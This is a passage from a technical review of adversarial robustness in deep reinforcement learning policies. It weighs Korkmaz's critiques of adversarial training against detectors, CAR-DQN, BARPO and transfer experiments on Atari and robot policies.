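Most impacts are close to 1 for every training method, so the table shows that adversarial training gives little protection against these changes, but not that it makes policies more fragile. The largest difference in favour of standard training is 0.038, for compression in Pong. The largest in favour of adversarial training is 0.98, for blur in BankHeist, where the standard policy failed and the SA-DDQN policy was almost unaffected.

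The exception may arise because blur removes high frequencies, which the 2021 spectra suggested SA-DDQN policies depend on less than standard policies do. But adversarial training does not always protect against blur, since RADIAL's impact under the same blur was 0.985.

Korkmaz bases her claim that adversarial training does worse on a different test, in which she varied the strength of one change at a time. She had already run such tests on SA-DDQN in a 2021 workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, varying rotation, contrast, compression and brightness. In the 2023 paper, brightness shifts from 3.1 to 20 had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained policy but a negligible impact on the standard policy. She reports that adversarially trained policies were also less robust over wide ranges of the other settings.

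The sweeps are better evidence than the table because they include strengths at which one policy fails and the other does not. A uniform brightness shift has a frequency of zero, so the brightness sweep also directly measures the damage from a low-frequency change of known size, which the 2021 spectra could not do. The result agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made image classifiers less robust at the lowest frequencies.

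However, the collapse at 3.1 is hard to reconcile with Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, in which SA-DDQN policies kept nearly all of their score in Pong and BankHeist under PGD at 3/255. That limit allows a uniform shift of three grey levels. PGD may have failed to find this shift, or Korkmaz's policy may have been more fragile. The policy's tolerance may also drop abruptly just above 3/255, since the SA-DDQN policy for Pong collapsed under PGD at 5/255.

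Sun and colleagues repeated four of the changes with their own standard and SA-DDQN policies, which scored as follows:

| Change | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Freeway, standard | Freeway, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

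SA-DDQN did better in five of the eight comparisons and worse in two. Both worse results were in Freeway, where SA-DDQN policies tend to have a lower clean score (30.0 in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, against 34.1 for Sun and colleagues' standard policy). Relative to those scores, the one-pixel shift lowered SA-DDQN's score by 6 points and the standard policy's by about 8. Sun and colleagues tested only one strength of each change, so the standard policy could still be more robust at other strengths. But their results contradict a general rule that adversarial training makes policies more fragile to such changes.

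They also tested a defence that uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to reconstruct the true frame from recent history before the policy acts. With this defence, the Pong policy scored between 14.6 and 20 under all four changes, so the altered frames and the history still contained enough information to play well, even after blurring. For a three-degree rotation and a shift of two pixels by one, the settings Korkmaz used in Pong, Sun and colleagues first trained the diffusion model further on rotated or shifted frames. The policy then scored 20 and 18.8, respectively. They add that people can easily see rotations and shifts of this size, although Korkmaz had described her changes as imperceptible.

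### Changes outside the norm ball

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that the methods' guarantees never covered such changes. SA-DDQN and RADIAL limit the harm from perturbations within a small norm ball, the set of all observations within a distance ε of the true one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives RADIAL's bound in this form. With ε = 1/255, the ball includes a brightness shift of one grey level but not a shift of 3.1 levels. It also excludes Korkmaz's rotations and one-pixel shifts.

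This reply is correct about the guarantees, since nothing in Korkmaz's results contradicts a certificate, but it is weaker as a defence of the training methods. Researchers use norm balls because they want policies to withstand small disturbances, and a slightly brighter camera image is a more ordinary disturbance than a worst-case pattern of pixels. If training against perturbations inside the ball made a policy less tolerant of those just outside it, users would need to know, even if every certificate were valid.

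The evidence for such a drawback is mixed. The sweeps suggest one, at least for brightness, but Korkmaz's table and the tests by Sun and colleagues do not. Korkmaz draws firmer conclusions in her later summaries. On her website, she says that standard reinforcement learning is robust to imperceptible natural changes, although her 2023 table reports standard policies losing nearly all of their score under changes she calls imperceptible. In her short 2024 paper, which reprints these sweeps and the 2022 results, she concludes that adversarially trained policies are neither robust nor safe.

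### Detecting perturbations from the curvature of the loss

If training cannot remove every sensitive direction, a program could instead try to recognise perturbed observations as they arrive. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen built a detector that measures how the loss J curves around each observation. As before, J(x) = −log π(x, a₀), where a₀ is the action that the policy takes on the observation it receives. The detector works as follows:

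1. Compute the gradient ∇J(x) and take a small step η = ε · sign(∇J(x)) / ‖∇J(x)‖₂.
2. Predict the loss after the step as if J were linear: J(x) + ∇J(x) · η.
3. Subtract this prediction from the actual loss J(x + η). Call the difference L(x).
4. Raise an alarm if L(x) is more than a set number of standard deviations from its average in a clean episode.

For a small step, J is approximately quadratic, and L(x) is about half the curvature of J along η times the squared length of the step. A negative value means J curves downwards along η. Measuring the curvature in every direction would require a matrix with one row and one column for each input value. The detector needs only one gradient and two passes through the network, so it can run during play.

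The reason this separates the two kinds of observation lies in how an attacker finds a perturbation. Suppose the attacker wants the policy to take a wrong action b and searches for an observation x′ that minimises

J_b(x′) + D(x′), with J_b(x′) = −log π(x′, b)

where D is a penalty for moving away from the clean observation. At a local minimum, this sum cannot curve downwards in any direction. If the curvature of D is at most c, the curvature of J_b must therefore be at least −c. When the attack succeeds, b is the action that the policy takes, so the detector measures the curvature of the same function that the attacker minimised.

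The loss can curve downwards more steeply around a clean observation, where this limit does not apply. Training adjusts the network's weights to work well over many observations, but nobody has searched the pixels of the clean observation for a minimum. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that L(x) was generally negative for clean observations and clearly higher for perturbed ones.

They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of clean observations would trigger it, then measured how many perturbed observations it caught in seven games:

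| Perturbation method | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 99.4% | 100% |
| Fast gradient, repeated with momentum | 91.0% | 100% |
| Fast gradient, repeated with Nesterov momentum | 86.5% | 100% |
| DeepFool (repeated steps to the nearest boundary) | 86.0% | 99.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3% | 98.8% |
| Elastic-net | 68.7% | 94.3% |

An earlier detector from image classification caught at most 11.8% of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations in any game. Given the theory, it is odd that the hardest attacks to detect are Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net searches, which explicitly minimise a loss plus a distance, as the proof assumes. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector catches nearly all perturbations made with a single fast gradient step, even though such a step need not end at a local minimum. They acknowledge that real attacks violate the assumption and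 present the proof as a qualitative guide. Something other than the proof's condition must account for part of the separation between clean and perturbed observations.

The chance of detecting an attack depends on how many frames the attacker perturbs. If the detector has an independent 68.7% chance of catching each perturbed frame, it misses five in a row about 0.3% of the time. An attacker who perturbs only one decisive frame escapes 31.3% of the time. A 1% false alarm rate means about 100 false alarms in every 10,000 clean decisions, so the policy would need a safe way to respond to them.

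### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors often fail against perturbations designed to avoid them. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen first tested their detector against an attack that had defeated the earlier image detector. The attack makes the network's outputs resemble those for a clean observation with a different preferred action. It reduced the earlier detector's success rate to less than 2%, but theirs still caught between 86% and 99% of perturbed observations in six games.

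A more direct attack adds the detector's own measure to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise c · (attack loss) + ‖δ‖₂² + λ · L(x + δ)

The last term pushes L back down towards the values typical of clean observations. L contains a sign function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker replaces that function with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The researchers ran the search for up to 30,000 steps and tried many values of λ and the other settings.

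| Game | Ordinary Carlini-Wagner | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

The detector still makes attacks harder, but in Alien and Seaquest it missed more than half of the perturbed observations. The figures also cover only attackers who give up at most 10% of the attack's impact. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that less detectable perturbations changed the policy's action less often, so an attacker willing to accept a weaker attack could evade the detector more often than the table shows.

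The proof does not extend to the other kinds of change in this section. Rotations, brighter screens, and shared directions computed on another frame or in another game do not come from a search around the current observation, so there is no reason to expect a local minimum there. All six methods in the detection tests computed a new perturbation for each observation, so the tests do not show whether the detector would catch the fixed directions that Korkmaz transferred in 2022.

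## 2024 to 2026: how adversarial training rearranges sensitive directions

Korkmaz's experiments give conflicting evidence about what adversarial training does to a policy. Her KMAP patterns from 2021 suggested that it changes which parts of the screen a policy is sensitive to. In 2022, she concluded that SA-DDQN and standard policies share the same sensitive directions. Her later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to summarise a policy's sensitivity over many frames and reported that the directions for the two kinds of policy are "disjoint". In 2026, she proposed that adversarial training distorts the values a policy assigns to actions. Other researchers argue that a policy can be both robust and optimal.

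### One direction for many frames

The 2024 method starts with the gradient of the loss J at each observation. This is the direction in which the policy's preference for its action a₀ weakens fastest. Korkmaz collected gradients g₁, …, gₙ over ten episodes and looked for the vector z of length 1 that maximises

average of (z · gᵢ)²

This is the principal sensitive direction, the single direction that best fits all the gradients. The program finds it in three steps:

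1. Turn each gradient into a matrix, called its outer product. The entry in row j and column k is the gradient's jth entry times its kth entry.
2. Average these matrices over all the observations to get a matrix L.
3. Find the eigenvector of L with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.

The last step works because the average above equals zᵀLz, which is largest when z is the top eigenvector.

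Suppose an observation has two values, and the gradients at three frames are (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The average of their outer products is diag(6, 1/3), so the principal sensitive direction is the first axis, with eigenvalue 6.

The squaring makes long gradients dominate the result, so one frame with the gradient (3, 0) outweighs eight frames with the gradient (0, 1). It also removes signs, so gradients of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) count as perfect agreement, although a step that weakens the policy's preference on one of these frames strengthens it on the other. A principal sensitive direction therefore need not be a sensitive direction in the 2022 sense, which requires that adding one fixed step to every observation lowers the score. Korkmaz does not report how adding a principal sensitive direction to observations affects policies' scores.

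The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so z and −z are equally good answers. Korkmaz notes that JPEG compression in Pong leaves the map emphasising much the same region but with the signs reversed, and this reversal therefore has no meaning.

### The feature correlation quotient

To compare two sets of observations, S and S′, Korkmaz takes the principal direction z′ of S′ and measures how well it fits the gradients of S. She divides this by the fit of S's own principal direction z:

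Λ(S′, S) = z′ᵀ L(S) z′ / zᵀ L(S) z

She calls Λ the feature correlation quotient. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if z′ fits the gradients of S as well as z does. In the example with three frames, a direction at 45 degrees to the axes gives (6 + 1/3)/2 = 3.17, so Λ = 3.17/6 = 0.53. For the second axis, Λ is 0.06.

The quotient does not measure angle. If the two eigenvalues were 6 and 5.9, the second axis would score 0.98 despite being at right angles to the first. A small quotient can also be well above chance. If a policy's sensitivity were spread equally over 100 directions in a space of 28,224 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.004.

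Korkmaz computed the quotient for standard policies. The set S always came from clean episodes. The set S′ came from a second batch of clean episodes with the same policy, or from episodes in which she altered every observation:

| Observations in S′ | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
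| Elastic-net | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Perspective | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

In Freeway, the principal direction is almost the same in both batches of clean episodes. In Pong, the direction from one batch fits the other batch only half as well as that batch's own direction, although the policy is the same. The matrices of the two Pong batches must therefore differ considerably, perhaps because a few frames with very large gradients dominate each batch. If the matrices were similar, the quotient would be close to 1 even with two nearly tied eigenvalues.

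Every alteration lowers the quotient except compression in Pong, which makes no difference. Korkmaz attributes the extra drop to changes in the non-robust features. But an altered policy also plays differently, so it encounters different frames. A Pong policy that loses every point gets more frames of the ball passing its paddle, and that alone might change its gradients. She could have checked this by recording the true frames from the perturbed episodes and computing the gradients on those.

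Another problem is that rotation moves the objects in the frame, so a policy that responds to the same visible objects before and after would be sensitive at different pixels. Rotation reduces the Freeway quotient to 0.14, while Carlini-Wagner perturbations leave it at 0.95. In Pong, the map for clean frames emphasises the strip where the paddle moves up and down, so at least some of the sensitivity involves an object that any good policy has to track.

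### Where SA-DDQN policies are sensitive

Korkmaz also mapped the principal sensitive directions of SA-DDQN policies in the same four games. Their sensitivity was concentrated in much smaller areas than that of standard policies, and in different parts of the screen. This agrees with her 2021 KMAP maps, which had the weakness of measuring sensitivity by turning whole pixels black. The new maps use gradients, which measure the effect of arbitrarily small changes.

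She also reports that the strongest frequencies in the Fourier spectrum are spread more evenly for SA-DDQN policies than for standard ones, and that where the spectrum of a standard policy extends along one axis, that of the SA-DDQN policy extends along the other. The more even spread probably follows from the map being more concentrated, since concentrated patterns tend to have more even spectra. A pattern that occupies a single pixel, for example, has equal strength at every frequency. The change of axis is harder to explain this way.

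The third difference is how sensitivity varies over time. Korkmaz plotted the squared length of the gradient at each step of play in RoadRunner, Freeway and Pong. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the squared length peaked sharply and varied much more for the SA-DDQN policies than for the standard ones. She describes this as "extreme instability".

The plots use standardised values, so they show swings relative to each policy's own level. For example, a standard policy might average 100 on some common scale, and adversarial training might reduce that average to 5, with peaks at 50. The adversarially trained policy would have far larger relative swings, but even its peaks would be lower than the standard policy's average.

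The loss J can also produce peaks when the network is no more sensitive than before. With two actions and T = 1, the gradient of J is the gradient of the gap between the Q-values, multiplied by 1 − π(x, a₀). This factor is 0.27 if a₀ leads by 1 and 0.007 if it leads by 5, which makes the squared length of the gradient about 1,600 times smaller. Korkmaz's 2026 paper shows that adversarial training widens the lead of the best action, so some of the peaks may occur when a normally large lead narrows. Plotting the gradient of the gap itself would remove this effect.

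The peaks also affect the maps, because large gradients dominate the calculation. A map for an SA-DDQN policy may therefore describe its few most sensitive frames rather than its typical behaviour.

### Shared or disjoint?

Korkmaz states in the abstract of the 2024 paper that robust training leads policies to learn "disjoint unstable directions". The paper cites her 2022 work but does not discuss the conflict with it.

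The 2022 and 2024 claims cannot both be literally true, because patterns with no pixels in common are at right angles and so cannot be the same direction. The measurements behind the two claims are still compatible, because the 2022 test used steps of a fixed length κ and the 2024 method describes arbitrarily small steps. As with her 2021 maps, a policy's leading direction can change while the old one still does harm at a large enough step.

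In the example with three frames, suppose that adversarial training shrinks the two gradients of (3, 0) to (0.3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The diagonal entries of L are then 0.06 and 0.33, so the principal direction moves from the first axis to the second. The old direction has a quotient of 0.06/0.33 = 0.18 in the new policy. With a generous κ, the 2022 test would still count it as shared.

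The claim that the directions are disjoint rests on a visual comparison of the maps. The main text reports no quotient between a standard policy and an SA-DDQN policy, although it would be simple to calculate by taking the principal direction of one and measuring how well it fits the gradients of the other. The same calculation could compare policies from two ordinary training runs, or policies for different games, which would test the 2022 claims about sharing without relying on scores. In Pong, even two batches of episodes with the same policy give a quotient of only 0.49, so a low quotient between differently trained policies would mean little unless it was clearly below that.

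A fuller test would add each policy's principal direction to the observations of both policies, with positive and negative signs and at several lengths, and record the scores. If the standard policy's direction ruined the SA-DDQN policy only at much greater lengths than it takes to ruin the standard policy, adversarial training would have reduced the sensitivity to that direction without removing it.

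### Accurate values and small perturbations

Korkmaz (2026) argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training distorts a policy's Q-values, which may explain why it moves sensitivity instead of just reducing it. Korkmaz uses "counterfactual values" to mean the values of the actions that the policy does not take.

Her first theorem concerns policies whose Q-values are linear functions of the observation. Such a policy is locally invariant if no change of length ε or less alters its preferred action in any state. She constructs a problem with two states, s₁ and s₂, at a distance of 1 from each other. With ε = 0.1, the true values are:

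| State | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.01 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Suppose a linear function is correct in both states. At a fraction ξ of the way from s₁ to s₂, it gives a₁ a value of 0.01 + 0.79ξ and a₂ a value of ξ. These are equal at ξ = 0.01/0.21, or about 0.048. Moving s₁ slightly further than this towards s₂, which takes about half the permitted perturbation, gives the wrong action the higher value. So linear values that are accurate in both states cannot be locally invariant here.

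Korkmaz then shows that inaccurate values can be robust. If the value function assigns 0.8 to a₁ and 0.7 to a₂ in s₁, the preferred action no longer changes within ε, but the value of a₁ is 80 times its true value.

The conflict in this example is real, but it can be much milder than one would expect from the factor of 80. Raising the value of a₁ in s₁ from 0.01 to 0.03 is enough to move the crossing point to a distance of 0.13, beyond the reach of the perturbation. A deep network can avoid even this small error by keeping its values constant close to s₁ and close to s₂ and changing them in between, which a linear function cannot do.

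### How the penalty reorders the worse actions

A second theorem deals directly with the SA-DDQN penalty. It uses a game with two states and three actions, where every action leads to the other state. Action a₁ is best in s₁, a₂ is best in s₂, and a₃ is second best in both. Each action has its own weight vector (w₁, w₂ and w₃), and these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

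The penalty depends on how close the most threatening rival can get to the best action under a small perturbation. In both states, that rival is a₃. Training can reduce the penalty by making w₁ and w₂ longer, which raises the value of the best action in each state, and by making w₃ shorter. But a₂ is also the worst action in s₁, and lengthening its vector raises its value there too. If the vectors change by 20%, the values in s₁ might change like this:

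| Action in s₁ | True value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1.2 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| a₂ | 0.08 | 0.096 |

The best action still ranks first, but its value is too high, and the other two have swapped places. Korkmaz proves in the supplementary material of *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that such a change can lower the total training loss. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, for instance, the penalty falls by 0.35 over the two states, while the average squared Bellman error rises only from 0 to 0.027.

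Her theorem adds the penalty at full weight, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave it a small weight. At a weight of 0.01, the loss in this example is lowest when the vectors change by about 1.6%. This changes the order of two actions only if their true values are within about 3% of each other. Some overestimation remains at any positive weight, but serious reordering requires a strong penalty or actions whose true values are nearly equal.

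The example also suggests how a principal sensitive direction could move, which Korkmaz does not discuss. When T is small, the gradient of J points along the runner-up's weight vector minus the best action's. Before the change, the runner-up is a₃ in both states, so the gradients point along w₃ − w₁ and w₃ − w₂. The direction that best fits both is 2w₃ − w₁ − w₂, scaled to length 1. After the change, the runner-up is a₂ in s₁ and a₁ in s₂, so both gradients lie along the line w₂ − w₁.

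The two principal directions are at right angles, and the old one has a quotient of 0 in the new policy. Yet a step of about 0.98 along the old direction still makes the new policy take a₃ in both states, compared with 0.73 before. Such a pair of policies would look disjoint on the 2024 measure and shared on the 2022 measure. The features have not changed, because each weight vector still points the same way.

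### Testing the order of actions in Atari

To find out whether trained policies value their worse actions correctly, Korkmaz made them take those actions. In a randomly chosen fraction of the states, the policy had to take the action that it ranked second, or the one that it ranked last. In all other states, it took its first choice. She plotted the loss of score, scaled like an impact, as the fraction rose from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve:

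| Game | Adversarial, second choice | Adversarial, last choice | Standard, second choice | Standard, last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.311 | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

If a policy ranks its actions correctly, taking its second choice should do less harm than taking its last. This is clearly true of the standard policies in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but the difference in Freeway is within the margin of error. For the adversarially trained policies, taking the second choice did more harm than taking the last in all three games.

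Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training assigns random values to the actions a policy does not take. But random values would make the second and last choices about equally harmful, so the figures suggest that the ranking is partly reversed. Her theorem offers a possible explanation, since the penalty lowers the value of whichever action comes closest to overtaking the best one, and that action is often a good alternative.

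The test measures more than accuracy, however. A Q-value describes the expected return if the policy takes an action once and then plays as well as it can. When the policy takes its second choice in half of all states, the reward it loses depends on how those mistakes combine.

The distortion doesn't affect unperturbed play, since a DQN uses only its highest estimate, but it could matter under attack. A minimal perturbation usually switches the policy to its second choice, and in BankHeist that choice was more than twice as harmful for the adversarially trained policy as for the normally trained one. Adversarial training may therefore make changes of action rarer but more damaging. If so, counting the few frames on which an SA-DDQN policy is still sensitive would understate how much an attack could harm it.

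Korkmaz also found that adversarially trained policies assign higher values to their best actions than standard policies do, although both earn similar scores. The supplement reports the same result for RADIAL, and reports that the action it ranks second in RoadRunner is harmful, so SA-DDQN's fixed margin cannot be the only cause of these effects.

She concludes more broadly that safety and alignment fundamentally trade off. By alignment, she means that a policy values its options in a sensible order, as people do. She supports the comparison to people by citing brain-scan research in which the values of options predicted people's decisions, but her own experiments involve only Atari policies. They show that several existing training methods distort the ranking of actions, but they don't show that every robust policy must have a distorted ranking.

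### The case that robust and optimal policies coincide

An optimal robust policy earns the most reward from every state against the strongest possible attacker. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that such a policy does not always exist. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that it does exist, and is the ordinary optimal policy, if a small perturbation never changes which action is best.

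If the same action is best for every observation within ε of the true one, a policy that always takes the best action for the observation it receives will take the right action even under attack. This condition fails in states at a boundary where the best action changes, but the researchers argue that such states are very rare in complicated tasks.

This does not contradict Korkmaz's theorem about linear values, because Li's group describes what is possible in the game, while the theorem concerns what linear functions can represent. In Korkmaz's example, the two states are 1 apart and ε is 0.1, so no permitted perturbation turns one state into the other, and a robust optimal policy exists. The difficulty comes from also requiring a linear function to give exact values.

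Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of standard DQN policies, even if the optimal policy is robust, to the way training measures error. Ordinary training keeps the average error low but allows large errors in tiny regions. Imagine observations as points on a line from 0 to 1, where moving up is always best by 0.1. Suppose the network is correct except in narrow spikes, one every 0.01, where it overvalues moving down by 0.2. If the spikes cover a thousandth of the line, the average error for that action is only 0.0002, and the policy performs almost perfectly. But every observation lies within 0.005 of a spike, so a tiny perturbation can always change the action. If the largest error were below 0.05, no spike could overturn the 0.1 lead.

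The theorem proves that such functions exist but doesn't show that trained networks resemble them. Still, it could explain fragility without any non-robust features in the game, because the spikes are errors of the network, closer to the "adversarial bugs" of the image literature.

Their method, CAR-DQN, tries to keep the largest error small. For each stored step of play, it looks for the perturbed observation at which the Q-value of the action taken is furthest from its Bellman target. It then gives more weight to the steps with the largest errors. Unlike the SA-DDQN penalty, this loss does not fall when the network exaggerates the best action's lead. The researchers compared it with training on the average error and on the squared error. Each cell gives the clean score and then the score under ten-step PGD at 1/255:

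| Game | Average error | Squared error | Largest error (CAR-DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 / 27.0 | 1,314.5 / 18.5 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

CAR-DQN matches or beats the clean score of standard training in every game except Freeway, where it scores slightly lower. Its scores barely drop under attack, so a policy can be robust at this perturbation size without earning less reward. The squared-error policy in Freeway also appears robust, but its clean score is so low that its actions may depend very little on the screen.

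The comparison changes two things at once, because only CAR-DQN trains on perturbed observations. In another experiment in the paper, which kept the perturbed observations but weighted all steps equally, the policies still scored 20.7 in Pong, 30.9 in Freeway, 1,316 in BankHeist and 36,760 in RoadRunner under PGD. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on the worst nearby observation. Concentrating on the steps with the largest errors helps mainly in RoadRunner.

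Korkmaz's 2026 tests included CAR-DQN, and she reports the same pattern as for SA-DDQN. Compared with standard training, taking the policy's second-ranked action does more harm and taking its last-ranked action does less. Her theorem about reordering does not cover CAR-DQN, which uses a different loss. Her tests and the CAR-DQN evaluation also measure different things, since a policy can earn a high score with and without perturbations while its estimates for the actions it rejects are in the wrong order. Nobody appears to have published a principal sensitive direction for a CAR-DQN policy, so it is unclear whether this training moves sensitivity in the way Korkmaz reports for SA-DDQN.

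### BARPO: training against a less harmful attacker

The 2024 argument applies to Q-learning. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends it to methods that learn action probabilities directly. In practice, though, training with those methods against the strongest attacker produces robust but mediocre policies. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens if the best policy is the same with and without an attacker.

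They answer that training rarely reaches the best policy. It adjusts the network's weights in small steps and stops where no small step helps. Ordinary training tends to stop at policies that score well but are fragile. Training against the strongest attacker subtracts a large amount from the expected reward of every fragile policy, which leaves regions of very low reward between the robust ones. Training may then be unable to get from a weak but robust policy to a better one without first lowering the reward. In an example with two states, training led about a third of the starting policies to the same poor solution.

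BARPO uses a less harmful attacker. The attacker chooses the perturbation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, whether or not the change lowers the reward. The policy learns to earn as much reward as it can under these perturbations. BARPO also includes some training without perturbations.

They tested it on four simulated robots, whose observations are lists of physical measurements such as joint angles, not images. For each method, they trained 17 policies and reported the median one. In this table, SA-PPO is the counterpart of SA-DDQN for the learning algorithm PPO. Each cell gives the clean score and the lowest score under six kinds of attack:

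| Robot | Standard PPO | Strongest attacker | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker lowered the clean score by 32% to 72%. BARPO's clean score was close to or above that of standard training, and its score under attack was the highest for all four robots. The gain over SA-PPO was small for Hopper but large for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The worst attack still lowered BARPO's score by 34% to 64%. These policies are much further from the theoretical ideal than CAR-DQN's Atari policies, although the tasks, attacks and perturbation sizes differ too much for a direct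 comparison.

The ordinary training included in BARPO does not explain its advantage. Adding ordinary training to training against the strongest attacker produced a HalfCheetah policy that scored 4,997 without an attack but only 1,086 under the worst attack, compared with 3,181 for BARPO. For Ant, the score under attack was 1,185, compared with 2,825 for BARPO. The choice of attacker made less difference for Hopper (1,130 versus 1,340) and Walker2d (2,496 versus 2,699).

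## Robot and world-model policies: do perturbations and defences carry over?

BARPO's simulated robots received joint angles and similar measurements. Many robot policies act on camera images instead, as Atari policies act on the screen, and researchers have tested whether perturbations transfer between three kinds of them. A behaviour-cloning policy learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. A world-model agent learns to predict how its environment will respond, then practises inside those predictions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Of the policies tested, only the world-model agents learned by reinforcement learning. The others learned from demonstrations, so they can show whether sharing occurs without training on reward.

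### Five ways to copy a demonstration

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy* compares five behaviour-cloning algorithms on three tasks for a simulated robot arm: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drink can to a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). The algorithms differ mainly in how they produce an action:

- Vanilla BC outputs it directly.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory and outputs a probability distribution over actions.
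- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and takes the best.
- Diffusion Policy starts from random actions and refines them in steps.
- VQ-BET predicts codes that stand for short sequences of movements.

All five algorithms use a ResNet-18 to encode 84 by 84 camera images. The researchers computed universal perturbations that change each pixel value by up to 0.0625, or about 16 grey levels. When a perturbation was computed on the policy it attacked, success in Can and Square fell to 5% or less for every algorithm. In Lift, IBC's success rate fell only from 76% to 69%, while Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET fell from 100% to 47% and 41% respectively.

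The next table shows success rates, in per cent, when the perturbation came from another policy for the same task. Each cell gives Can first, then Square. Where source and target use the same algorithm, they come from different training runs. The table leaves out IBC as a target because IBC almost never completed either task.

| Source | Vanilla BC | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
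| Random noise | 72 / 64 | 83 / 41 | 99 / 96 | 93 / 68 |
| Vanilla BC | 2 / 7 | 48 / 4 | 31 / 93 | 91 / 47 |
| LSTM-GMM | 24 / 47 | 48 / 0 | 61 / 89 | 83 / 41 |
| IBC | 47 / 63 | 57 / 1 | 88 / 90 | 84 / 41 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 50 / 22 |
| VQ-BET | 46 / 43 | 52 / 1 | 50 / 87 | 30 / 10 |

Most perturbations did more harm than noise, and those from Diffusion Policy were the most harmful. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET were also the most resistant targets. In Square, Diffusion Policy kept a success rate of at least 87% under perturbations from the other four algorithms, but a perturbation from another Diffusion Policy run cut it to 12%. The noise control is somewhat weak because uniform noise within the same limit has only about 58% of the l2 norm of a perturbation that uses the full limit at every value.

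Perturbations transferred much less in Lift. Vanilla BC, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET all kept success rates of at least 93% under perturbations from other algorithms. Diffusion Policy still succeeded 97% of the time and VQ-BET 100% under perturbations from another run of the same algorithm, so the perturbations that had cut their success to 47% and 41% were largely specific to one set of weights. The largest reported reduction in success from transfer in Lift, 88%, was for LSTM-GMM. Random noise alone cut its success from 95% to 41%, and the transferred perturbation cut it to 11%.

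The IBC policies for Square never succeeded in tests with random noise, yet perturbations computed on them cut LSTM-GMM's success rate from 41% under random noise to 1%. A source policy therefore doesn't have to be good at a task for its perturbations to transfer. It may still have learned relevant features from the demonstrations, but the transfer alone does not show that those features help a policy succeed. The researchers do not determine whether the transfer is caused by shared visual features or by similar designs, training losses or behaviour.

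### Transfer between world-model agents

*ARB4WM* covers four agents trained with reinforcement learning: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. Each agent encodes the camera image and combines it with a memory of earlier frames to form an internal state. It uses this state to choose actions and estimate future reward. The agents have the same size and training budget and differ mainly in the loss that shapes their internal states.

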